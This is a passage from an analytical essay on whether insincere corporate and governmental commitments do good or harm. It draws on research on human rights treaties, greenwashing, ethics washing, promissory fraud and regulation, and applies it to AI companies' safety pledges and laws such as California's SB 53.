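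The case is good evidence that words can matter, but it is one case, and other explanations are possible. Germany wanted stable neighbours, and many businesses expected to profit from new markets. Governments may also have found it convenient to say that their principles left them no choice.

Ukraine is a more recent example. It applied for EU membership within five days of the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* describes how President Volodymyr Zelenskyy used rhetorical action against the many obstacles to membership. The EU made Ukraine a candidate within four months, but the war also gave EU governments strong strategic reasons to do so, so it is difficult to tell how much the arguments mattered.

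An appeal to a community's values is much weaker when whoever makes it doesn't satisfy them. Turkey's EU membership talks began in 2005 and later stalled, and opponents of its membership could reply that Turkey itself didn't meet the EU's democratic standards. The appeal is also weaker when the audience rejects the values. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, find strong overall support for Schimmelfennig's theory, but warn that because of populist and anti-liberal forces, researchers must specify more carefully when it applies. A politician whose voters despise the EU's liberal values loses nothing by contradicting those values. Similarly, critics can't shame a company with its old safety pledge if its investors and customers now admire it for moving fast.

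### Empty promises on human rights

Human rights treaties allow a larger test, because many governments have ratified them and continued to imprison and torture their opponents. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six of the main United Nations treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. They used reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International to score each country each year on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then examined how the score varied with the number of treaties a country had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, after allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and previous repression.

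Countries that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to have worse human rights scores, while countries whose citizens belonged to more international organisations tended to have better ones. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Since nobody enforces the treaties, governments ratify them for show and may even use them as cover for further abuse. But the treaties also make human rights a standard that few governments dare to reject openly, and campaigners use that standard to pressure governments.

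To show the size of these effects, they calculated how likely an otherwise average country was to practise "widespread" repression. This is the middle point on their scale, where political imprisonment is extensive and political murder may be common.

| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no links to international organisations | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong links | 14% | 26% |
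| Autocracy, no links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong links | 24% | 37% |

Ratifying all six treaties is associated with an increase of 12 to 14 percentage points in the probability of widespread repression, and strong links are associated with a decrease of 7 to 9 points. If both associations were causal, an autocracy that ratified all six treaties and built strong links would be 5 points more likely to practise widespread repression than one that did neither, which would weaken the case for empty promises.

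However, the harmful effect of ratification is the less reliable of the two findings. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for changes over time common to all countries, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. The association with international organisations remained, but it may partly reflect that governments that let their citizens join foreign organisations are more tolerant to begin with.

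A more basic problem with using the study to defend insincere commitments is that it doesn't show that a government's empty promise helps its own citizens. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think campaigners can put pressure on a government whether or not it has ratified anything, and they didn't test whether links to civil society help more in countries that have ratified. The study fits better with the idea that many governments' promises, sincere and insincere, together gave human rights a standing that campaigners could use everywhere. This would be norm signalling on a large scale.

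### Simmons's more hopeful findings

Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, reaches a different conclusion about the treaties themselves. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, finds that ratification leads to better practice on average, and describes three ways in which it can do so:

- Ratification puts a subject on the national agenda. Officials have to consider how to carry out a treaty that they might otherwise have ignored.
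- Lawyers can use the treaty in court. A small rights group in Israel argued before the Supreme Court that the convention against torture prohibited "moderate physical pressure" on detainees. This shifted the burden to legislators, who would have had to authorise the practice explicitly.
- Citizens can organise around it. Women's groups in Japan used a treaty to press for a law against the worst forms of discrimination at work.

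Simmons expects the last of these to depend on the type of government, because people organise only if they have both something to gain and a chance of getting it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a group in a stable dictatorship might value new rights at 100 but have a 1 per cent chance of winning them, so its expected gain is 1. In a stable democracy, the chance might be 80 per cent, but most rights already exist and the remaining gain is worth only 2, so the expected gain is 1.6. In a country between the two, a 20 per cent chance of a gain worth 50 could give an expected gain of 10. As expected, Simmons finds that treaties on political rights and torture have their greatest effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

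Companies may follow the same pattern. A public pledge to stop at a danger threshold should make the most difference in a company whose leaders disagree about stopping, because it helps the side that wants to stop. A board already determined to stop hardly needs a pledge, and a founder with complete control can ignore one.

An experiment offers some direct evidence that people hold governments to their commitments. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) describes surveys in the United States and Colombia that asked whether the country should restrict abusive interrogation even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of the participants, selected at random, also read a single sentence saying that their country had ratified a treaty prohibiting such abuse. This raised the share who answered "yes" from 56 to 67 per cent in the United States and from 37 to 50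 per cent in Colombia. The participants were mainly students and academics, who may respect treaties more than most people do, and answering a survey takes much less effort than putting pressure on a government.

Simmons finds that most governments that ratified were sincere, so the average improvement may come largely from governments that meant to improve. This makes her results less useful for defending insincerity. The insincere ratifiers included autocrats, who were more likely to ratify towards the end of their time in power, presumably because their successors would face the consequences. Directors who expect to leave before a pledge falls due have the same incentive.

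She also doubts that ratification shields abusive governments from criticism. She and Richard Nielsen found virtually no evidence that ratifying two of the main treaties brought a country more trade, investment or aid. The US State Department gave 3,625 daily press briefings between 1991 and 2008 and never publicly acknowledged a ratification. If foreign governments hardly notice that a country has ratified, ratification seems unlikely to protect it from their criticism.

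The two sets of findings may conflict partly because of how researchers measure abuse. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, argues that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Suppose a country's police tortured 100 people a year and monitors found out about 30 of them. Twenty years later, the police torture 60 people a year and monitors find out about 40. The country's record looks worse although its conduct has improved. Because countries also ratified more treaties as monitors became stricter, ratification can seem to have made abuse worse. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss, 2017) corrects for this and finds that countries that ratify treaties show more respect for human rights.

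Other researchers doubt that conditions have improved as much as the correction implies. Governments that are already reforming may also be more likely to ratify. On balance, ratification seems unlikely to make governments more brutal. It probably helps in some countries where people are free enough to use it, and does little in stable dictatorships.

If journalists and researchers examine AI companies more closely each year, they will find more broken pledges even if the companies are becoming more reliable.

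### Lenient rules that become strict

An organisation that sets standards for an industry has to choose how demanding to be. Strict rules make members behave well but put most companies off joining, while lenient rules attract many companies, most of which may do nothing. Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn (2021), in *A Bait-and-Switch Model of Corporate Social Responsibility*, suggest that it can be better to let companies join on easy terms and tighten the rules once they are members.

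An example with invented numbers shows how an empty commitment could do good. Of 100 companies, 20 would join a strict safety standard and comply with it. A lenient standard would attract those 20 and another 60 that only want the logo. Five years later, the organisation that runs the lenient standard introduces the strict rules. If 40 per cent of the 60 then comply and the rest leave, 44 companies comply (20 + 24), more than twice as many as if the standard had been strict from the start.

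Some insincere members might stay because leaving is more embarrassing than never having joined. They may also have appointed staff to handle the standard, who will argue for staying, and their customers may expect the logo. Companies that would never have agreed to the final rules at the start accept them in stages, because each new requirement is a much smaller burden than leaving.

The example assumes that the 20 sincere companies go on behaving well during the lenient years. If half of them relax because they see that nobody checks, only 10 are left, and the organisation needs one in six of the insincere companies to start complying to match what strict rules would have achieved. The harm done during the lenient years also counts, because anyone who trusts the logo then will be wrong about three members out of four.

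International efforts to protect the ozone layer followed a similar sequence. In 1985, governments signed a convention that didn't require any particular cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol, and then made them much stricter. But many of these governments meant what they signed, and substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable, so this is better evidence for starting with weak requirements than for getting insincere governments to sign.

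Responsible Care also tightened its rules, but the outside certification it added made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. A trade association will often struggle to make its rules much stricter because its members vote on them, including those that only want the logo. Starting with a weak commitment and tightening it later seems more promising when an outsider controls the tightening, such as a legislature that turns a voluntary standard into law.

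The method is also somewhat underhand, because an organisation that hides its plan to tighten the rules from the companies it recruits is making an insincere commitment of its own. It can avoid this by announcing at the start that the rules will become stricter, but fewer insincere companies will then join.

### Reminding people of what they said

Psychologists have tested whether individuals change their behaviour when they notice their own hypocrisy. In induced hypocrisy experiments, participants speak publicly in favour of a behaviour they already believe in, then recall times when they failed to practise it. The discomfort of noticing the contradiction should make them want to live up to their words.

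In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*, Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) asked some sexually active students to record a speech urging others to use condoms, and then to recall times when they hadn't used one themselves. Other students did only one of these things, or neither. Afterwards, all the students could buy condoms cheaply. Of those who had done both, 83 per cent bought some, compared with between a third and a half in the other groups.

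*Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) reports an earlier experiment, done during a drought in California. The researchers approached women on their way from a university swimming pool to the showers. Some women signed a poster urging people to take shorter showers and also answered questions about their own water use. These women then showered for less than four minutes on average, compared with about five for women who weren't approached. Women who did only one of these tasks fell in between.

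These experiments are more convincing than most surveys because they measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. They also separate the effect of speaking from the effect of being reminded. Students who only made the speech were no more likely to buy condoms than those who neither spoke nor were reminded, which suggests that a public commitment may do very little until somebody points out the gap between the speaker's words and actions.

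But the participants already thought that condoms and short showers were a good idea and were bad at acting on it, so they weren't insincere in the sense that matters here. A director who privately thinks the danger threshold is nonsense has no such belief for his conduct to contradict. The method should work best on directors who are sincere but weak-willed, and on the many employees who agree with a pledge without thinking much about it. The effects also concerned a single purchase or shower, whereas halting a training run could cost a company billions of dollars, and directors can share out the responsibility for not halting it until nobody feels much discomfort.

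People can also relieve the discomfort in other ways. Stone, Wiegand and colleagues (1997), in *When Exemplification Fails*, repeated the condom experiment but offered some students only a chance to donate to a homeless shelter, and most of them took it. When students could choose between donating and buying condoms, most bought condoms. People can therefore substitute an unrelated good deed when they have no chance to do what they advocated. Nike's grants to communities, which did nothing for the pay of its own workers, look rather similar. A critic who wants a company to honour a particular pledge should ask for that and not accept a donation instead.

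### Specific words, leverage and believers

Almost all of these mechanisms work better when the original words are specific. Lawyers could use the convention against torture because it prohibits torture, but they could have done little with a declaration that a government "values human dignity". A company's declaration that it puts safety before profit is similarly hard to use. A lenient standard can still be specific if it requires one small thing that outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of a particular test. Responsible Care's pollution code was both lenient and vague, so critics could rarely show that a member had broken it.

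Somebody must also be able to penalize the company for ignoring its commitment. The Eastern European applicants could put little pressure on the EU by themselves, but they had allies among its members. A company's critics need similar help from people it can't easily do without. For an AI company, these include researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, large customers and governments. They can't do much unless they know the company has broken its pledge, and a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside finds out.

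It matters whether staff believe in the pledge, because they see the test results first and can object before the company has done anything irreversible. Their belief can also turn out to be right even when their employer is cynical, since a safety team that takes an insincere pledge seriously may build the tests, write the procedures and hire the people that make it possible to keep. However, executives who never meant the pledge can close the team.

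If each of these three conditions held half the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only one time in eight. In practice, they tend to make one another more likely, since a specific pledge attracts people who believe in it and gives them something definite to defend. But an insincere company can work against all three by choosing vague words, keeping its tests secret and giving the safety team no authority. Its pledge is most likely to do good if the company misjudges how seriously other people will take it, as Western European governments perhaps did when they invited countries they thought could never join.

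## How an empty commitment does harm

Staff, critics and legislators can use an insincere pledge well, but only if they realize that someone has to enforce it. People who believe the pledge may drop a bill they would otherwise have pursued, or accept a job or buy a product they would have refused. People who recognize that it is insincere may stop trusting honest companies too. The evidence for these harms is uneven. The most widely discussed is that voluntary promises might weaken public support for regulation, but this effect has been surprisingly hard to find in experiments.

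### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argues that companies and governments often treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. One of his examples is a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had obtained the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

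Wagner's other main example is the European Commission, which announced in 2018 that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission didn't simply call for companies to respect those rights, which already existed in law. Nobody can go to court over a guideline. The Commission also threatened to regulate AI more strictly, but didn't specify when. Wagner thinks only frequent and well-publicised violations would have persuaded it to act, and asks whether people who care about the rights should therefore start violating them.

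Wagner isn't against ethical commitments as such, and lists six minimum conditions for taking one seriously. The organisation should:

- involve everyone with a stake in the matter, early and regularly
- provide for independent oversight from outside
- be open about how and why it reaches decisions
- keep to a stable list of standards and be able to justify its choice of them
- not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
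- say how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

The last two conditions are the most relevant to displaced regulation. An AI company could go further and say in its pledge that it would support a law requiring the same thing, or explain why it wouldn't.

Defenders of voluntary rules reply that such rules often become the template for law, since they give legislators wording that companies have already tried out. The European AI guidelines are a fairly good example. An expert group published them in 2019, and two years later the Commission proposed a binding AI Act. The final version, adopted in 2024, refers to the group's principles and bans some uses of AI. The guidelines didn't prevent a law, though they may have delayed one.

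Delay can itself do harm. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a formal model of how companies, activists and regulators interact, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would prevent 80 accidents a year but needs three years to pass. A modest voluntary programme would prevent 20 accidents a year from the start, but would make legislators wait longer. If companies keep to the programme, it prevents 60 accidents in the first three years, but each further year of waiting leads to 60 more accidents than there would have been under the law. The programme then does more good than harm as long as it delays the law by less than a year. If companies ignore it, it prevents nothing, and every year of delay leads to 80 more accidents.

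### Whether voluntary steps weaken support for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, so a company that fears a strict law has a reason to recruit its rivals to a modest programme.

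Later experiments found a much smaller effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 people, chosen to be representative of the US population. They told some participants about companies' real voluntary efforts and then asked about laws that legislators had passed or proposed. They also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of action by a whole industry.

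| Voluntary effort | Proposed law | Change in support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste | Refundable deposits on plastic bottles | No significant change |
| Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees | A full ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, or a labelling rule | A rise of about 3 points out of 100 |
| Action by the whole industry on the same insecticides | Regulation of those insecticides | No significant change in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on what they believed companies were doing |

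The Walmart study is the most informative because Kim and colleagues designed it to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose a subject that few people have firm views about and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with lower support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with higher support. Wagner's mechanism therefore seems to exist, but another one roughly cancels it out. The two might not cancel out for a company that everyone knows is lobbying against the law.

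AI companies' pledges don't seem to have satisfied the American public either. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 per cent of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62 to 24 per cent. The institute favours regulation, but other pollsters get similar results. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a survey of more than 1,600 people, found broad scepticism that AI companies can regulate themselves. Twice as many people trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic.

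A company can avoid a law without changing the public's mind, so these polls don't settle the matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make a company's lobbyists more credible to regulators. They also didn't repeat the experiments with activists and officials, who have more influence over what goes into a law than an average voter does.

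*Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (Kubinec and Mahajan, 2025) suggests that fossil-fuel companies understand this. Kubinec and Mahajan searched 11 million social and political advertisements in data from Meta, and distinguished greenwashing that aims to attract customers from greenwashing that aims to avoid regulation. Much of the second kind came from organisations that hadn't disclosed their links to the industry. Its targets included left-leaning communities where fossil-fuel companies own assets, and they found comparatively little sign of an attempt to influence national opinion. The study doesn't measure whether the advertisements worked, but a national survey could easily miss any effect on one county's decision about a pipeline.

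Exposing a company may not do much for regulation either. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (2022), Kolcava ran a survey experiment with 2,112 people and found that their attitudes shifted but their policy preferences changed only modestly. Kolcava concludes that short-run changes in public support for regulation are unlikely to restrain companies. Voters seem to hold fairly stable views on regulation, which are hard to change through either companies' good works or bad publicity. The risk that a pledge will displace a law is probably greater in private meetings with officials, where it is also much harder to study.

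### False reassurance

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system suggest drug doses. The system would save $10 million, but a serious failure would cost $100 million, so the hospital should use it only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent. The hospital correctly puts the chance at 15 per cent. Then the developer publishes an impressive safety pledge that it doesn't mean, and the hospital lowers its estimate to 5 per cent. The hospital buys the system, which it would otherwise have correctly rejected. The pledge hasn't changed the actual chance of failure, so the hospital's expected loss is $5 million.

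People who feel reassured may also take fewer precautions. The hospital might skip its own tests because it thinks the developer has done them. A government that expects companies to stop at a danger threshold may not plan for a company that carries on.

Jobs and investments raise the same problem. An engineer who joins a company because of its pledge may spend years making its models more powerful, which she wanted to avoid. Kubinec and Mahajan mention that Deutsche Bank paid the US financial regulator for overstating how much weight its funds gave to environmental and social factors. Some investors had probably chosen the funds because of those claims.

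There is reasonable evidence that voluntary efforts improve a company's image. In Kim and colleagues' first study, people who learned about Coca-Cola's plastic pledges thought the company more moral and more credible, although it became no better at persuading them for or against a law. In a survey by the food marketing firm C.O.nxt, over half of consumers said that "natural" and animal-welfare labels made them more likely to buy meat, dairy products or eggs. But shoppers may not act as they say they do, and people think much harder about choosing an employer or a hospital's software than about choosing eggs.

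Distrust of AI companies gives the general public some protection from empty commitments, but it gives less to the people with the most at stake. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, published in 2023 shortly after the first White House commitments, reports that most Americans supported the commitments but many didn't trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. Engineers who apply to AI companies are likely to be more trusting than average, because an engineer who believes that all of these companies are lying won't apply to any of them.

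### How pretenders can drive out careful companies

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. Insincere safety pledges could drive out careful AI companies in the same way. Suppose three developers sell similar models, but only one developer is careful. Customers value the careful developer's model most because it is less likely to leak their data or make expensive mistakes, but it costs the most to supply.

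| Developer | Value of its model to a customer | Cost of supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100 | $85 |
| Average | $80 | $72 |
| Careless | $60 | $40 |

If customers can tell the models apart, all three developers can sell at a profit. Suppose the other two developers copy the careful one's safety pledge, and customers have nothing else to go on. Customers will then pay at most $80, the average value of the three models. The careful developer would lose $5 on each sale, so it leaves the market. The average value of the remaining two models is $70, which is less than the middle developer's costs, so it leaves too. Only the careless developer is left, and customers pay it at most $60. That is no more than its model is worth, so in a sense nobody is cheating them any longer, but they can't buy the safer models they would gladly have paid more for.

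A few pretenders needn't ruin the market. If every developer were either careful or careless, customers would pay $60 plus $40 times the share of models made by careful developers. Careful developers could stay in business if this price were at least $85, which requires them to make at least 62.5 per cent of the models.

A real company would probably stop being careful before it stopped selling models. If customers pay the same price either way, dropping the tests and safeguards saves it $45 per model. This may be the most important harm in the example, because a company that can get customers' approval with a pledge has no commercial reason to spend money on improving.

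The example fits some kinds of safety much better than others. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its own patients, but it may not pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. Even fully informed customers would buy too little of that second kind of safety, so honest pledges wouldn't solve the problem. The example probably applies better to hiring. If some researchers will accept lower pay to work for a careful company, a rival that copies its pledge can hire them on the same terms without spending anything on safety.

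Akerlof pointed out that markets have ways of dealing with uncertainty about quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. Customers also learn from using a product, but they can't learn about a rare catastrophe this way until it is too late.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive at best. Fairly clean chemical plants tended to pollute more after joining Responsible Care. That is roughly what one would expect if being cleaner than other members brought them no benefit, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger didn't test this explanation.

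In AI, careful companies haven't left the market. Anthropic and OpenAI, which got the Future of Life Institute's highest grades, are among the largest developers. But even those grades were mediocre, and both companies have weakened their pledges. This could be because the market doesn't reward real safety, but a race between companies could have the same effect even if customers knew exactly what they were buying.

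### Distrust of honest companies

When one company turns out not to have meant its pledge, people may reasonably start to doubt the others, because the discovery is evidence about the whole industry. Suppose outsiders think that either 80 per cent or 30 per cent of AI companies' pledges are sincere, and consider the two equally likely. They then give any particular pledge a 55 per cent chance of being sincere. If they discover that one randomly chosen company was insincere, they should conclude that the lower figure is more likely. Their confidence in the next company's pledge then falls to 41 per cent, even though that company has done nothing to deserve it. After a second such discovery, their confidence falls to 34 per cent.

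*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) makes the same point without calculations. Elsayed uses "AI washing" to mean exaggerated or false claims about AI, mostly about how much of it a product uses. The term also covers publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits to support it. Elsayed compares this to greenwashing, which misdirects investment and undermines the credibility of genuine environmental efforts. The argument is plausible, but Elsayed offers no measurements of trust to support it.

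Barnett and King found that chemical companies' share prices fell after a competitor's accident, which suggests that investors judge a company by what happens to others in its industry. This is some indirect evidence that one company's broken promise could hurt the others. But an accident also gives investors reason to think that similar plants are dangerous and that new laws are coming, so share prices might respond differently to a broken promise.

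Broken safety pledges can't be the main cause of distrust in AI companies, because Ipsos found that distrust in 2023, before most of the well-known reversals. Technology companies had already damaged their reputations in other ways. In 2018, for example, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users without their permission.

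Exposing an insincere company can also help an honest one, if customers switch to it. Losing trust isn't always bad for the people who lose it. If only 30 per cent of pledges are sincere, someone who becomes more sceptical will make better decisions. The loss of trust harms companies that mean what they say, which must find a more expensive way to prove it, and anyone who would have benefited from believing them.

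### A narrower debate

An ethics programme can also influence which questions people think to ask. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has given the fullest philosophical account of this. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she criticises companies for using ethics as a façade. In a later version of the article, published in the special journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she makes three moral arguments against most ethics work inside technology companies.

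First, an empty commitment does society little good. In-house ethicists depend on the company's money and on senior managers' approval, so they can improve products but rarely challenge the business model. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its own ethics process.

The second is that the work lacks intrinsic value, the value that moral inquiry has when people pursue it for the sake of truth or justice. Bietti thinks this value depends less on the ethicists' motives than on which questions they are free to ask. Suppose a company's ethicists discover that its facial recognition system makes more mistakes with black faces than with white ones. If they can recommend fixing the errors but can't ask whether the police should have the system at all, they aren't fully engaged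 in moral inquiry.

Bietti's third argument applies even when the work is sincere and useful. It concerns the effect of ethics washing on what the public knows and imagines, which she calls its epistemic function. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. The board may well decide these cases fairly, but it draws attention to individual posts, while Facebook remains free to design the algorithms that choose what billions of people see. The public may think that somebody has dealt with harmful speech online, and stop looking for other solutions.

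Bietti also repeats an account of the group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. After months of discussion about limits on the use of AI, company representatives insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". AI companies' safety frameworks could narrow debate in a similar way. If legislators debate only where a company should set its danger threshold, they may never ask whether the company should be the one to set it.

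A word can also lose its usefulness when people use it too broadly. A company may use "safety" for everything from preventing a catastrophe to stopping a chatbot from insulting people. Voters who ask for safe AI might then think they have got it when the company has only made its chatbot polite.

It is hard to test whether a company has stopped people from imagining something. The effect isn't complete, since the EU went on to ban some uses of AI and most American voters still want required reviews. Ethics boards don't always serve their companies' interests either. Bietti notes that the board at Axon, which sells technology to police forces, recognised the importance of public oversight of facial recognition. Her argument is more convincing as a warning about what legislators and journalists pay attention to than as a claim about what the public can imagine.

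### Ethics bashing

Bietti is equally critical of "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics altogether in response to ethics washing. Some critics treat ethics as a weak substitute for law or justice. Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti replies that anyone who calls a company's ethics board a sham, or says the public deserves a binding law, is making a moral argument. Someone who gives up on ethics can still call a company's pledge ineffective, but can't explain why it wrongs anybody.

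Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, suggests that companies find ethics easy to misuse partly because one style of it consists of drawing up lists of principles. Companies can choose the principles that constrain them least, and nobody has to say what those principles require in a particular case. Van Maanen cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour.

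As an alternative, van Maanen describes a 1970s American commission on medical research. Its members had very different religious and educational backgrounds, but they could usually agree on what to do in a specific case and disagreed only when they turned to the principles behind their decisions. Critics of an AI company could likewise ask what it would do if its newest model failed a particular test while a rival was weeks ahead. They will probably learn more from that than from asking whether the company is committed to responsible development.

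## Legal penalties, outside checks and the risk of silence

Dishonest companies give up false pledges only when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of exposure, exceeds what the pledge earns them. Public anger is often too small a penalty. Courts and regulators can raise the penalty, and outside inspectors can raise the chance of exposure. But a company can avoid both by promising less or saying nothing, so rules against false pledges may also discourage some honest ones.

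### Promissory fraud

American courts treat a promise as implying that the speaker intends to keep it, so someone who promises without that intention may commit promissory fraud. *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, by the legal scholars Ayres and Klass, sets out this area of law and proposes changes to it. An English court applied the same idea in 1885. Directors had invited the public to lend their company money for horses, vans and better buildings, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Bowen held that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion", a remark that Ayres and Klass quote in an earlier article, so the directors had misstated a fact even though they were talking about the future.

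Most claims of this kind concern contracts, and a pledge on a website usually isn't a contract. The person who sues must also have had good reason to rely on the promise and must have lost something by relying on it. An engineer who took a lower salary because a company had pledged to stop at a danger threshold might qualify, but someone who only read about the pledge in a newspaper almost certainly wouldn't. Ayres and Klass give the example of a credit card company that charges an applicant a higher rate because it knows the applicant is a terrible risk. The company can hardly claim that it relied on the applicant's promise to pay, and a legislator who never believed a safety pledge would have the same difficulty.

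A broken promise never proves fraud by itself, because the speaker may have changed his mind. Ayres and Klass list better evidence:

- The speaker broke the promise soon after making it, and nothing had changed in between.
- He made no preparations to keep it.
- He knew when he made it that he couldn't or wouldn't keep it.
- He had deceived people in other ways that suggest a scheme.
- He had broken similar promises without excuse or explanation.

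If the person making a promise believed at the time that keeping it would benefit him, he probably meant it. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a guide for lawyers who bring these cases, similarly advises them to look for facts from the time of the promise, such as a conflicting plan.

Ayres and Klass also want courts to consider the odds. People care about a speaker's intentions mainly because they help predict what he will do. Unless the context suggests otherwise, Ayres and Klass would take a promise to imply at least a 50 per cent chance that it will be kept. Suppose a board promises to stop at a danger threshold and sincerely intends to, but a halt would bankrupt the company and its lenders would never allow one. The board has misled people about the odds, though not about its intention. If it was only careless, Ayres and Klass would make it compensate people for losses they suffered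 by relying on the promise, but wouldn't call it fraud. Courts didn't recognise such a claim in 2006, when Ayres and Klass were writing.

They don't expect a speaker to mention every remote event that would stop him, since nobody promises to do something no matter what happens. But he should mention a condition if he has special reason to expect it to matter. By this test, an AI company has to disclose a plan to carry on if its rivals do, since it can be nearly certain that some of them will.

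For deliberate fraud, one penalty Ayres and Klass propose is the speaker's gain divided by the probability of enforcement, which is just enough to cancel the expected gain. Juries would have to estimate that probability, and Ayres and Klass admit that this would be hard in practice.

A company that makes an insincere pledge and then keeps it faces little legal risk. In *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, Klass and Ayres (2004) explore whether someone could be liable without breaking the promise, but in their later proposals they accept that the harm nearly always comes from the failure to perform. The law is much more lenient on this point than Kant, who held that the company wrongs people as soon as it makes the pledge.

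### Puffery

A company whose words prove hollow can also argue that they were mere puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company tried this in an English case of the 1890s. It had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and claimed the money. The judges rejected the defence, partly because the advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

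Modern companies are rarely so specific. In 2019, an American appeals court dismissed a claim by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna, who had cited statements about integrity and legal compliance in documents such as its code of ethics. The court thought these statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A court would probably say the same of "We put safety before profit."

The defence is reasonable, since without it any café that advertised the best coffee in town could be sued. But it rewards vagueness, because a company that promises to "develop AI responsibly" takes almost none of the legal risk it would take by promising to stop at a measurable threshold. The defence also assumes that nobody relies on such words, which is doubtful for AI companies because some researchers choose an employer partly for its professed values.

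### The European rule on future claims

Consumer-protection law can often address washing without proof of what the company intended. American regulators generally ask whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, and don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

The European Union has gone further for environmental claims. Under a directive that has applied since 27 September 2026, a company may not advertise its future environmental performance to consumers unless it has a detailed, realistic and publicly available plan. An airline that advertises net-zero emissions by 2050, for example, must have a plan for reaching that goal. The plan must include measurable targets with dates and details such as the resources the company will spend. An independent expert must check progress regularly and make the findings available to consumers.

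The directive also restricts vague praise, which the puffery defence tends to protect. Companies can't call a product "eco-friendly" without recognised evidence of excellent environmental performance, and they can't base a claim that it is carbon neutral on paying somebody else to cut emissions.

An opinion article republished by the NewClimate Institute shows why requiring a plan could matter. Its writers complain that companies can announce climate targets without disclosing how they will meet them, so journalists and investors can't tell what the targets mean. Outside approval doesn't necessarily help. The Science Based Targets initiative, which validates corporate climate targets, approved those of both H&M and the fast-fashion company Shein. H&M has backed its target with a commitment to renewable electricity across its supply chain, whereas Shein's 2030 target allows its emissions to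 more than double from their 2021 level. The European rule could fail in the same way if the independent experts accept weak plans.

The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and it doesn't cover AI safety. A similar rule for AI companies would bar them from advertising that they "will stop" at a threshold unless they had published who would give the order, how they would test for the danger and how they would pay for the pause.

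### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids these companies to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they are following their framework, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

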